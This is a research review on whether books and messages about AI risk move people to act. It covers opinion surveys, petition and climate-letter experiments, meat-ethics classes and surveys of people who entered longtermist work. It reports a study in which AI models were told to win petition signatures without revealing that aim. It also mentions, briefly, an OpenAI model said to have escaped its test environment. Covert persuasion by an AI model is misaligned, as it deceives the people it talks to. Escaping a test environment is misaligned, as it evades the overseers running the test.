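Some of these researchers also asked about intentions. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* (2023) covers the same surveys from April 2023. Before the news items, 24% of participants said that laboratories should pause training more powerful systems for six months, and afterwards 39% did. Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The rating rose by 1.5 points after Yudkowsky's article and by 0.1 after one from Fox News. The referendum was hypothetical, so participants did not have to act on their ratings. In its other report on the surveys, the Observatory recommended that future studies collect data on behaviour.

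For a master's thesis at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no such article. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports that the frightening article raised people's sense of the risk and their support for a pause the most. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, apparently in part because its readers thought regulation would work better, though the difference could be chance. This fits the evidence in the previous section that frightening messages do more when they say the remedy works.

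The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say that they would read more about the risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. Asking about conversation was useful because it is what MIRI wanted most from readers of its advice page. The thesis has no later survey to show whether the conversations took place.

Campaigners have mostly wanted to know which message to use. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last of the six themes. The researchers, who work for communications and policy groups, conclude that a title as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may put most people off. The ranking can't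 establish that, because people might still act on the message they find least compelling and fail to act on the one they prefer. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The newest tests suggest that messages about AI risk may be better received if they mention extinction last. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals of both sexes reacted to such messages. The version that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. These findings cover only how people reacted during the sessions, and according to *Artificial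 intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes included support for a petition on responsible AI development and signing a petition, but their article reports results only for people's beliefs about AI's risks and benefits.

Only one study in this section asked people what they did afterwards, and it involved AI researchers rather than general readers. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments that highly intelligent systems might not do what their designers intended and might resist being shut off. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023, *Quantitative analysis of interviews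 with 97 AI researchers*).

Gates (2023) adds in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, so the 15% is about a dozen researchers. None of these dozen or so had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, though not everyone had been asked. This is a reason to be cautious about using stated interest to predict who will act.

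The figure is still weak evidence. Gates emailed a yes-or-no question to people who had talked with Gates for up to an hour, and "new actions" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a research project. There was no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, some of whom would surely have started something new in the same months. And AI researchers who are persuaded by the argument can act on it immediately at work, which very few readers of a popular book can do.

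## Experiments that measured political action

Two large studies from 2026, one about petitions in Britain and the other about climate change in the United States, recorded what people did after hearing an appeal. Research on AI-risk messages has almost never done this. Neither study tested a message about AI risk, although the British one used an AI to persuade people.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

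*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults had typed conversations with AI models, lasting seven minutes on average. Participants were randomly assigned to their conversations. Most talked to a model instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. About a fifth, the comparison group, discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or fluoride.

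The petitions were real and came from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Woodland Trust. A participant could give up at any point, and she counted as having signed only if she went to a separate website, entered her name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button.

Petition signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Actions that required money or effort changed less. In the first experiment, participants gave the petition's organisation an extra 8p from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. This increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

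### Changing minds and getting signatures

The researchers also asked participants how strongly they supported the petition, before and after the conversation. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, using five AI models with three kinds of instructions each. Across these versions, the correlation between how much support rose and how much signing rose was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. If people signed mainly because the conversation had changed their minds, the versions and strategies that raised support most should also have raised signing most.

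Versions that left participants feeling they had learned more also tended to raise support more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between perceived learning and signing were weak and negative, at −0.15 and −0.16.

Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act (the implementation intentions described earlier) raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from letting the model choose among the other strategies as it went along.

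Facts may still help, since a conversation in which the model supplied many of them produced about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect. But every conversation that supplied facts was also designed to get a signature, and a form followed straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show how much the facts did by themselves. The request and the form may also explain why eight different strategies had such similar effects on signing.

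The near-zero correlations compare versions of the conversation rather than individual people, so they don't show whether people who change their minds are more likely to act. For example, one version might convince 30 of every 100 people, with 10 of those 30 signing. Another might convince only 10 of every 100, with all 10 signing. The first version would convince three times as many people but get the same number of signatures, even though everyone who signed in either version had first been convinced.

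The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on only 15 versions and eight strategies. By the usual formula, the true correlation could lie between about −0.47 and 0.55 in the first experiment and between −0.60 and 0.79 in the second. Random error in each version's result also tends to push a correlation towards zero, and the first experiment had only about 430 people per version. The experiments could therefore have missed a moderate link between persuasion and signing.

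The message that changes the most opinions may not be the one that prompts the most action. A publisher who tested several drafts of a book on AI risk and chose the one that worried readers most would have little reason to expect it to produce the most letters to Congress. Nearly all the rankings of AI-risk messages in the previous section are based on opinions, so they also give little reason to expect the top-ranked messages to prompt the most action.

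Facts about what an action achieves may work better than facts about the problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later study by much the same team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and professional canvassers ask people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI used information about what a gift would accomplish, and was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That fits the finding on fear appeals that people respond more when they are told the remedy works. But the study compared AI with humans rather than one kind of information with another, so something else about the AI could explain the difference.

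### Letters about climate change

The American study came closer to what people who write books on AI risk ask of readers, because participants could write to their representatives. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 short messages and exercises on 31,324 US residents. The invitation called it a "new research study" and didn't mention climate change, so people couldn't have signed up out of interest in the subject. Each intervention took about five minutes, and a comparison group watched a video on tying knots.

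Every participant could then write a letter, which the researchers delivered, or split $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation. The researchers paid out the choices of 100 people picked at random. For other actions, such as attending a climate march, participants only said whether they would take part.

In the comparison group, which had just been learning to tie knots, 41% wrote a letter. That figure therefore mostly shows how many people will write when a box for the letter is already on the screen. The researchers counted any message of ten characters or more that expressed a clear view, including hostile ones. About 34% wrote in favour of climate action.

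The most consistently effective intervention emphasized that collective action can be effective and that taking part has emotional benefits. Participants learned that the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists, had helped advance policies through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. They watched a video about the energy of climate marches, recalled or imagined making a friend through climate action, and read that taking action could make them happier. The intervention raised an index of public advocacy by 10 percentage points, and indexes of political and financial advocacy by 6 points each.

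The index averages four answers, two of which are promises to march and to start a conversation, so a ten-point difference doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred took action. A demand effect, in which participants respond as they think the researchers want, is also likely. The intervention included a quiz on whether sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching do any good, and participants then had the chance to do or promise each of these things.

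In a follow-up experiment with 1,986 people, the researchers tested the messages about efficacy and emotions separately and together. Neither alone significantly raised people's willingness to march, but the two together raised it by 8.5 points. This suggests that MIRI should tell people both that a large march on Washington could work and that they might enjoy it.

### Teaching people about policy

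Another of the 17 interventions was a video lesson on three climate policies: a ban on new combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax that pays for cash transfers, and a programme of green infrastructure. Participants watched the video and then answered questions that checked their understanding. In earlier research, the same video had increased Americans' support for the carbon tax by *d* = 0.33.

The table compares its results with those of the efficacy intervention, using figures from Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *Supplementary Materials*. Changes in promises and in willingness to join a campaign are in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and all other changes are in percentage points. Changes in yes-or-no answers were converted from odds ratios. A dagger marks a result that was statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

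| Outcome | Policy lesson | Efficacy and emotional benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a letter, whatever its view | −3 | +2 |
| Wrote a letter supporting climate action | −3 | +5† |
| Share of $10 given away | −1 | +7† |
| Said they had signed a petition | +1 | +5† |
| Said they had joined a mailing list | +2 | +6† |
| Willing to share a video | +7† | +13† |
| Willing to join a political campaign | +3† | +9† |
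| Promised to support a pro-climate candidate | +1 | +6† |
| Promised to start a conversation | +3 | +8† |
| Promised to march | +2 | +8† |
| Promised to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels | +2 | +5† |
| Promised to fly less | +3 | +9† |
| Promised to eat less red meat | −1 | +2 |

The lesson made people more willing to share a video and somewhat more willing to join a campaign. It didn't increase letters or donations, the two outcomes the researchers could observe directly. Its 3-point gain on the public advocacy index is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These results count against the information-deficit model, though the lesson was about policies rather than the danger. Another intervention, closer to a book's warning, presented climate change as the biggest threat to global health this century. It made people more willing to make promises, but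 they wrote no more letters than the comparison group.

About 20% of the comparison group left before finishing the knot video, compared with 12% of the efficacy group. Judging by the standard errors, the researchers counted people who left early as not having written a letter. An intervention could therefore seem to increase letter-writing merely because people found it less boring than the knot video and stayed to the end.

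The most effective message for letters presented protecting the environment as patriotic. Here is a rough correction for people who left early:

- comparison group: 41% of the 1,739 who started wrote letters, which is 52% of the 1,383 who reached the questions
- patriotic message: 47% of the 1,743 who started wrote letters, which is 54% of the 1,529 who reached the questions

After the correction, the gap falls from six points to two. The corrected figures aren't quite fair either, because people who sit through a video on knots may be unusually diligent. Goldwert and Vlasceanu also calculated how far early leavers could have distorted the indexes. The efficacy intervention's effect could be from 1 to 15 points on public advocacy and from −5 to +12 on political advocacy. The policy lesson lost nearly as many people as the knots video, so differences in dropout are less likely to explain its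 failure to produce letters.

Nobody knows whether any of these effects lasted. The researchers contacted participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied. They found no differences between the groups, but with so few replies they could have detected only the most durable effects.

### From a petition to a book

A book probably has a much smaller effect on comparable actions than the seven-minute conversation that raised signing by 19.7 points. The British participants earned about £12 an hour and had a form in front of them when the conversation ended. A reader who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at night and wants to write to Congress has to find her representative's address the next day, and she may have changed her mind by then.

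Spending ten hours with a book might build a commitment that a seven-minute conversation with a chatbot can't. But a chatbot can answer the particular objection that is stopping someone from signing, whereas an author has to guess it in advance.

The researchers in the British study paid people for their attention, and they suspect that getting attention at all is the main obstacle to influencing behaviour. People who buy a book give it their attention willingly, but they are also more likely to have agreed with it beforehand.

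AI risk may also be unlike the causes in these studies. The closest was nuclear war, and the results were fairly consistent across the petitions. But nearly everyone already knows what a nuclear war is and why it would be bad. A reader who has never heard the argument that a superintelligent machine might escape human control probably needs some information before signing a petition. Facts could therefore matter more for action on AI than for action on trees or pigs.

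Because of these differences, the size of the effects is a poor guide to how large the effects of books would be. The gap between changing opinions and prompting action is more likely to apply to books, because it appeared in both countries, with different causes and different kinds of message.

### Persuading and mobilising

Political scientists distinguish persuading people who disagree or have no view from mobilising supporters to act. In the British experiments, the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who had. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions changed less only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this wasn't the only reason.

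A simple explanation is that people sign only when their support is strong enough. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed her mind considerably, but she is still only neutral and has no reason to sign, whereas someone who began at 6 may only need to be asked.

The American results offer weaker support for the idea that the messages mostly mobilised people who already cared about the climate. Many interventions increased advocacy among Democrats and few did among Republicans, but after adjusting for people who left early, no difference between the parties was statistically significant.

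Opponents can be persuaded. In the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after a conversation with an AI. The British petition results suggest only that initial opponents are less likely to act straight away.

The earlier calculation of nine actions per thousand buyers counted only readers who needed convincing. Suppose instead that 600 of the thousand already agree with the book but have never done anything about it. With the same invented percentages at each step, the numbers who act are:

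- already agreed: 600 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18
- needed convincing: 400 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6

The book prompts five times as many actions from readers who already agreed with it as from readers it persuades, partly because most readers who don't already agree are never persuaded. Persuaded readers would account for most of the actions only if fewer than about 23% of buyers agreed beforehand. Nearly all of Soares's Harvard audience already thought AI risk should be a global priority.

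The two accounts predict different results for a real book. If books mainly mobilise, the extra letters should come from readers who were already worried but hadn't yet acted. The letters should arrive soon after reading, and their number should depend heavily on whether the last chapter makes a clear request. Sceptical readers would become more worried but do nothing, and committed activists would carry on as before. If books mainly convert, the extra letters should come from readers who began unconvinced, and the books that change the most minds should produce the most letters. To tell which account is right, researchers would need to ask readers about their views and past actions before giving them the book.

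Both accounts could be true at different times. A sceptic might read *Obsolete* in October, become a sympathiser, and get a campaign email about a bill in Congress the following spring. If she then writes to her senator, the book and the email both contributed. Both of these studies measured their participants within minutes, and researchers who did the same when she finished the book would record a change of mind but no action.

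## Books, films and classes followed by checks on conduct

Other researchers have studied people weeks, months or years after they read a book, saw a film or took a class. None of these studies was about AI risk. Most were about food, partly because universities can look up what their students bought for lunch. One book changed students' opinions, but most of that change had disappeared a year later. A single lecture seems to have changed students' eating habits for three years.

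### A book for 2,000 freshmen

In the summer of 2007 the University of Pennsylvania mailed Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma* to about 2,000 incoming freshmen and asked them to read it. The 464-page book traces American meals back to their sources and criticizes industrial farming. Once on campus, the freshmen heard a lecture on the book and discussed it in groups with faculty members.

Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*, used this programme to study the book's effects. Because the university chose the readers, self-selection is much less of a problem than with people who buy a book. The researchers surveyed an introductory psychology class at the start of the autumn term, comparing 320 freshmen with 274 older students who hadn't received the book. A year later they surveyed the next class, which included 172 sophomores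 who had received it as freshmen. No student took part in both surveys.

About 54% of the freshmen said they had read all or most of the book, 40% had read some or a little, and 6% hadn't read any. Everyone rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 10. The table shows how much more strongly students who had received the book agreed than students who hadn't.

| Statement | Gap within weeks | Gap after a year |
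|---|---|---|
| The quality of the American food supply is declining | +1.95 | +0.54 |
| I oppose subsidies that promote eating corn | +1.27 | +0.57 |
| I am inclined to buy organic food | +1.30 | −0.08 |
| I am inclined to buy local produce | +0.89 | −0.32 |
| I am reluctant to eat meat | +0.87 | −0.16 |
| I am committed to the environmental movement | +0.87 | −0.27 |
| I distrust major corporations | +0.56 | +0.26 |
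| Average of all seven | +1.11 | +0.07 |

The gaps on the statements about the food supply and corn subsidies were statistically significant in both years, though they shrank by more than half. The other five statements showed no significant gap in either year. The average was significantly higher at first, but not a year later.

Hormes and colleagues suggest that the two opinions lasted because they were new to most students and didn't require them to do anything. Buying organic food or giving up meat conflicts with habits, and a student who started eating meat again might also have returned to her old opinion of it.

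The study did not record what anyone ate. The researchers asked students whether they avoided animal products, but only as background information. They mention that similar numbers of 2007 and 2008 freshmen avoided red meat, although only the 2007 freshmen had received Pollan's book. This weakly suggests that the book led few students to become vegetarian in the first weeks.

The older students had already spent a year or more at university, which might have changed their opinions and could explain part of the results. However, the 2007 freshmen also scored 0.8 points higher on average than the 2008 freshmen, who hadn't received the book. Judging from the test statistics, only about 50 of the 274 older students answered the attitude questions, so the true average gap in 2007 could have been between about 0.4 and 1.8 points.

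Freshmen who read more of the book agreed with it more, but those who already agreed may have been more likely to keep reading. Some may also have felt they were supposed to agree with a book the university had assigned. Hormes and colleagues think this unlikely, since students freely admitted not finishing it and gave it a wide range of ratings. The researchers can't separate the effect of the book from that of the lecture and discussions, so reading it alone might have had less effect.

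### What philosophy students bought for lunch

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, used records of conduct. They divided the students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and discussed it with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with an essay by Peter Singer about giving to charity. Both groups also received a link to an optional video.

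The three researchers disagreed about what would happen. Singer, who is well known for advocating vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable change.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the 1,143 students in the study. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Nobody had told the students that researchers would look at their purchases, so they probably didn't change what they bought to match what the researchers wanted.

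The same three researchers ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). Everyone in three courses read Rachels, and half of the discussion groups also watched an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. This time the comparison group was 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The table covers purchases of any price.

| Study and group | Contained meat before class | Contained meat after class |
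|---|---|---|
| 2020, meat ethics | 28% | 25% |
| 2020, charity | 28% | 29% |
| 2021, reading and film | 30% | 21% |
| 2021, reading without film | 30% | 25% |
| 2021, no class | 31% | 30% |

The fall among students who didn't see the film was only just statistically significant. The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the 730 students who took the class, far fewer than they had hoped for.

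Most students who cut back did so moderately. In the first study, the researchers checked the purchases of the students who bought the least meat, and only one appeared to have become vegetarian after the class. The effect showed no sign of fading for at least several weeks. The researchers planned to follow the second group for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented them.

Neither study assigned students entirely at random. In the first, students in the spring courses joined discussion groups without knowing which topic they would get, but assignment in the autumn was more haphazard. In the second, students had chosen to take philosophy. Reassuringly, the groups in both studies bought meat at nearly the same rate beforehand. Some of the drop in meat purchases may also come from students replacing burgers with snacks rather than vegetarian meals.

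One test in the first study found no difference between the groups. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used it chose a vegetarian meal. But only 373 students used the voucher, so the test can't rule out a difference of about six percentage points, which is close to the fall in the main result.

All the teaching assistants who taught meat ethics in the first study were vegetarians, so students might have been imitating them. The follow-up makes this less likely, because students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut back about as much as the others.

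Students' opinions about eating meat were only weakly related to what they bought. In the first study, the share of purchases containing meat had a correlation of −0.13 with thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and −0.22 with planning to avoid it. In the second study, the film had no detectable effect on opinions, but meat purchases fell most among students who saw it, so a survey alone would have missed the change.

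### A lecture and 100,000 meals

Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante followed students for much longer in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023). They randomly assigned some economics classes at a Los Angeles college to hear a 50-minute talk about meat. About half of the talk was on climate change and most of the rest on health. It ended with a request to eat less meat, and students received a list of plant-based meals in the college's dining halls. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the other classes learned about economic inequality.

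The researchers then examined about 103,000 meals bought by 213 students. Students who had heard the talk reduced the share of their meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points over three years, compared with the other classes. They bought an average of about 440 meals each after the talk, so this is roughly 25 fewer meals with meat per student.

The effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Some of that growth occurred because students in their final year at the time of the talk, who seem not to have changed their diets, graduated and dropped out of the records. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the effect was steadier, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

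Schwitzgebel and colleagues give a less encouraging account of the first year. They write that the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54% after the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Their figures cover purchases by the students who heard the talk, whereas Jalil and colleagues measured the change relative to the other classes. Both accounts could be right if the other classes had begun eating more meat, but the share in those classes stayed between about 65% and 67%, so a rise there could explain little of the difference. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* quotes the summary of the first-year results, in which the effect was stronger in the first semester but remained statistically significant through the full academic year.

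The disagreement and the study's design are both reasons not to rely too heavily on the three-year result. Jalil and colleagues randomised whole classes, and there were only ten, so chance could easily produce groups that differed. The classes that heard the talk were buying less meat even before it (59% of meals against 66%). The researchers adjusted for each student's earlier purchases, but that doesn't correct for differences in how the classes' diets would have changed without the talk. The records also leave out anything students ate off campus.

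A demand effect is unlikely here, because few students would change what they ate for three years to please a guest lecturer. Students from both sets of classes ate in the same dining halls, so some in the comparison group may have copied friends who had heard the talk. If they did, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, found larger effects from a roughly 40-minute video about how meat harms the environment, but they recorded only one meal per person. In Edinburgh, 73% of those who saw it used a café voucher for a vegetarian or vegan meal, against 29% of those who watched a film about renewable energy. That comparison covers only 39 of the 70 people recruited, because most of the others never used their vouchers. In Cambridge, about 20% of students who saw either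 that video or one on the ethics of eating animals chose the plant-based option for a formal dinner, while nobody in the comparison group did.

Hankins and colleagues also cite studies in which lessons about meat changed what people knew, thought and intended but not what they ate.

### Carbon offsets near cinemas

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary in which the former vice-president Al Gore warns about climate change. The study used the sales records of Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sells carbon offsets. Buyers of offsets pay towards projects that reduce emissions, such as planting forests, to make up for their own emissions. Since nobody had assigned people to watch the film, Jacobsen compared offset purchases in zip codes within ten miles of a cinema showing it with purchases in zip codes farther away.

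In June and July 2006, when the film made most of its money, offset purchases in the nearby zip codes rose by about 50% relative to the others. The difference had fallen close to zero by October. Purchases did not rise again a year after the film's release, when the extra buyers' annual offsets would have run out.

These were real payments, averaging about $100, and the buyers were not trying to please a researcher. The film's credits suggested actions such as changing light bulbs and planting trees, but not buying offsets, so the buyers had found their own way to respond to a general call to action.

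The number of extra purchases was small. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to 182 more offsets from Carbonfund. If other sellers saw the same percentage rise, the national increase was about 7,280. The film took in about $20 million in those two months, or around three million tickets at 2006 prices. That is roughly one extra offset for every 400 tickets.

People who live near cinemas that show documentaries differ from people who don't, and the film tended to open in more liberal areas. But the two sets of zip codes followed similar trends before the film opened and after it left, so a lasting difference between them can't explain a two-month rise. The rise could still have come from something else that happened near those cinemas at the same time, such as local news coverage, which may have persuaded people who never saw the film.

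Jacobsen concludes that people who bought an offset because of the film didn't buy another a year later, and notes that Carbonfund didn't remind them to. The evidence that they didn't renew is weaker than it sounds. If half of the extra buyers had renewed, they would have added 91 offsets, or about 10%, to the roughly 900 that people in nearby zip codes bought in a typical two months. People in more distant zip codes bought only about 120 in the same time, and with numbers that small, chance could easily hide a 10% rise.

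### Why some effects lasted

These studies don't establish that changes in behaviour outlast changes in opinion, because none of the researchers followed both in the same people for a year. Jalil and colleagues tracked meals, and Hormes and colleagues tracked opinions, so the difference in their results could come from other differences between the two studies, including the small comparison group at Pennsylvania. If changes in behaviour do last longer, the most likely reason is that choosing a different lunch is easy and the choice comes up every day.

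Every dining hall station at the Los Angeles college had at least one vegetarian main course, so a student who left the talk meaning to eat less meat could do so within hours. She then had hundreds more chances, enough to form a habit. Offsets cost money, and the next occasion to buy one came a year later, with no reminder.

An easy action might also help an opinion last. If students at Pennsylvania returned to their old views because they had never changed their diets, students who did change their diets had less reason to return to theirs. The weak correlations at Riverside suggest that eating habits may also change with little influence from opinions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues speculate that some students simply found ham less appealing after the class.

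Discussion with a teacher probably helps, at least by making people pay attention to an argument they might otherwise have skipped. But discussion can't be the whole explanation, because the freshmen at Pennsylvania discussed Pollan's book with faculty and most of the effect still faded.

Other people's behaviour may matter more. In the follow-up study at Riverside, students could anonymously pledge at the end of their discussions to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. A teaching assistant reported that in one group a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. A third of the students who answered the later questionnaire said they had kept the pledge, though nobody checked.

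Evidence on whether social reinforcement makes changes last is mixed. In *Legumes or Meat?*, advice to eat more legumes still had an effect a month later only if it had come with a message that other people were changing their diets too. In *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, a similar message made no difference to how much meat people said they ate over a week. The freshmen at Pennsylvania had all received the same book, but most of their new opinions still didn't last.

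### Reading alone about a political problem

A person who buys *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and reads it at home has no teacher, no classmates and no place like a dining hall to act on it. Writing to a legislator takes about half an hour. She might have a good occasion to do it once or twice a year, when Congress is considering a bill, which is not often enough to form a habit. In these respects she is more like the people who bought carbon offsets than the students who changed their lunches.

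Some of a reader's new beliefs could last. The idea that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone is new to many readers and doesn't conflict with their daily habits, much like the opinions about corn subsidies that lasted among the Pennsylvania students. But a reader can also hold such a belief for years without acting on it. Congress was rewriting the farm bill, which governs farm subsidies, during those students' first year. That would have been a good time to write a letter about subsidies, but the survey had no question about whether any of them did.

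Students' responses to Singer's essay on charity are another reason for caution. Singer argues that people should give away money they now spend on luxuries, which is a larger sacrifice than skipping meat at a meal. After reading and discussing the essay, students were less likely to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the essay may have backfired or given students a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up. They didn't measure donations.

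If the dining-hall results carry over to AI at all, they most likely apply to how readers use it. Someone who uses a chatbot at work decides several times a day whether to open it, and could start using it less the day after finishing a book. Even this may be harder than choosing a different meal, because her employer may expect her to use AI and there may be no good substitute. MIRI also doesn't ask its readers to use AI less.

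Reading groups, which both MIRI and Lovely encourage, would make reading a book more like taking a class. Members would have people to argue with, and a group that met monthly could spend half an hour of each meeting writing letters. People who choose to join a group may already be more likely to act, so to find out whether this works, researchers would have to assign some readers to groups and others to read alone.

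## What readers of AI-risk books are known to have done

Nobody has tracked readers of a book on AI risk the way Jalil and colleagues tracked students in the dining halls. The evidence about these readers comes from a survey of people who went into related work, public records, and readers' own accounts of what moved them. It suggests that a few people made very large changes after reading about AI risk, including some that the writers opposed, but it can't show what share of readers did anything.

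### People who joined the field

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed 217 people, most of whom did "longtermist" work or were interested in it. This work aims to improve the distant future, partly by preventing human extinction, and AI risk is one of its main subjects. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the grantmaker wanted to learn what had drawn them to this work so that it could make better funding decisions. It mostly invited people whom it or its advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good in their careers.

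Open Philanthropy asked about influences in two ways. Respondents first listed anything since they were 11 that had raised their "expected positive impact" above that of classmates or siblings with similar abilities and backgrounds, and chose the four most important items. They then saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them, on a scale that the researchers converted to points from −10 to +10, and picked the three that had helped most.

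The table shows how the credit was divided. The middle column combines several measures, while the last column uses only the items that respondents came up with themselves.

| Influence | Share of credit, leaving out individual people | Share of credit, including individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and online forums | 10–20% | about 10% |
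| Conversations with particular people | – | about 30% |

Conversations earned about twice as much credit as writing. Even the 15% makes writing look more important than it was, because it leaves out everything that didn't fit one of the four categories, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. Respondents named 867 top factors in all, and only about 38% of those fitted. Writing therefore made up about 6% of the total:

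0.15 × 0.38 × 867 ≈ 49

If each of those 49 mentions came from a different person, a little under a quarter of respondents put a piece of writing from the list among the four things that mattered most to them. That is still a lot of people saying that something they read changed their working lives.

*Superintelligence* isn't ranked separately, because the published results combine each author's works into one entry. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were three of the seven influences that did best across the different measures. The other four were 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice), the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute (the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed), and local and university groups. Rose doesn't put the seven in order. No entry received more than 10% of the points.

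Some of these answers depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second as an influence when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unaided. Respondents knew that it would see their names with their answers, so they may have given the answers they thought it wanted, though seeing a name on a list also helps people remember it. Local groups ranked first or equal first unaided, but fourth or seventh from the list. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves, naming one influence as a top factor and later choosing another over it.

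It's also odd to rank books against friends and groups, since they often influence the same person one after another. A student might hear about AI risk from a friend, read *Superintelligence*, join the group at her university and then take a job that someone in the group told her about. She would credit whichever of these she remembers best.

Respondents first came across effective altruism or similar ideas at an average age of 20. A 20-year-old can act on a book by choosing a different master's degree, but a 45-year-old accountant would have to leave her profession. Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey took effect between 2015 and 2018, so the results apply much more to early readers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky than to people who bought a bestseller in 2025.

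### The readers nobody surveyed

Open Philanthropy began with people who had acted and asked what had influenced them. To find the share of readers who act, a researcher would have to begin with readers. Suppose that 50 people changed careers because of a certain book:

- if 5,000 people had read it, 1 reader in 100 changed careers
- if 500,000 people had read it, 1 reader in 10,000 did

A survey of the 50 would give the same results in both cases, because the readers who carried on as before would not be surveyed. Even if all 217 of Open Philanthropy's respondents had read *Superintelligence* and changed careers because of it, they would be about 0.1% of 200,000 readers.

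Rose admits that the data are mostly about "success stories". They leave out people who started towards this kind of work and gave up, and anyone the writing put off entirely. The second group may be large. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and even respondents, who had stayed, were more often negative about influences associated with that community than about others on the list.

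The survey could also miss readers who acted. Someone who read *The Precipice*, gave 10% of her salary to charity and never met a grantmaker would not have received an invitation, and neither would someone who wrote one letter to Congress. The survey therefore can't establish a minimum or maximum for the share of readers who act.

An organisation that gives away books could run a cheap version of the trial described earlier. If more people asked for a copy than it could supply, it could choose the recipients by lottery. A year later, it could ask everyone who had requested a copy for records of their letters and donations. Some people who lost the lottery would buy the book anyway, so the measured effect would be smaller than the true one.

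### Copies, readers and pledges

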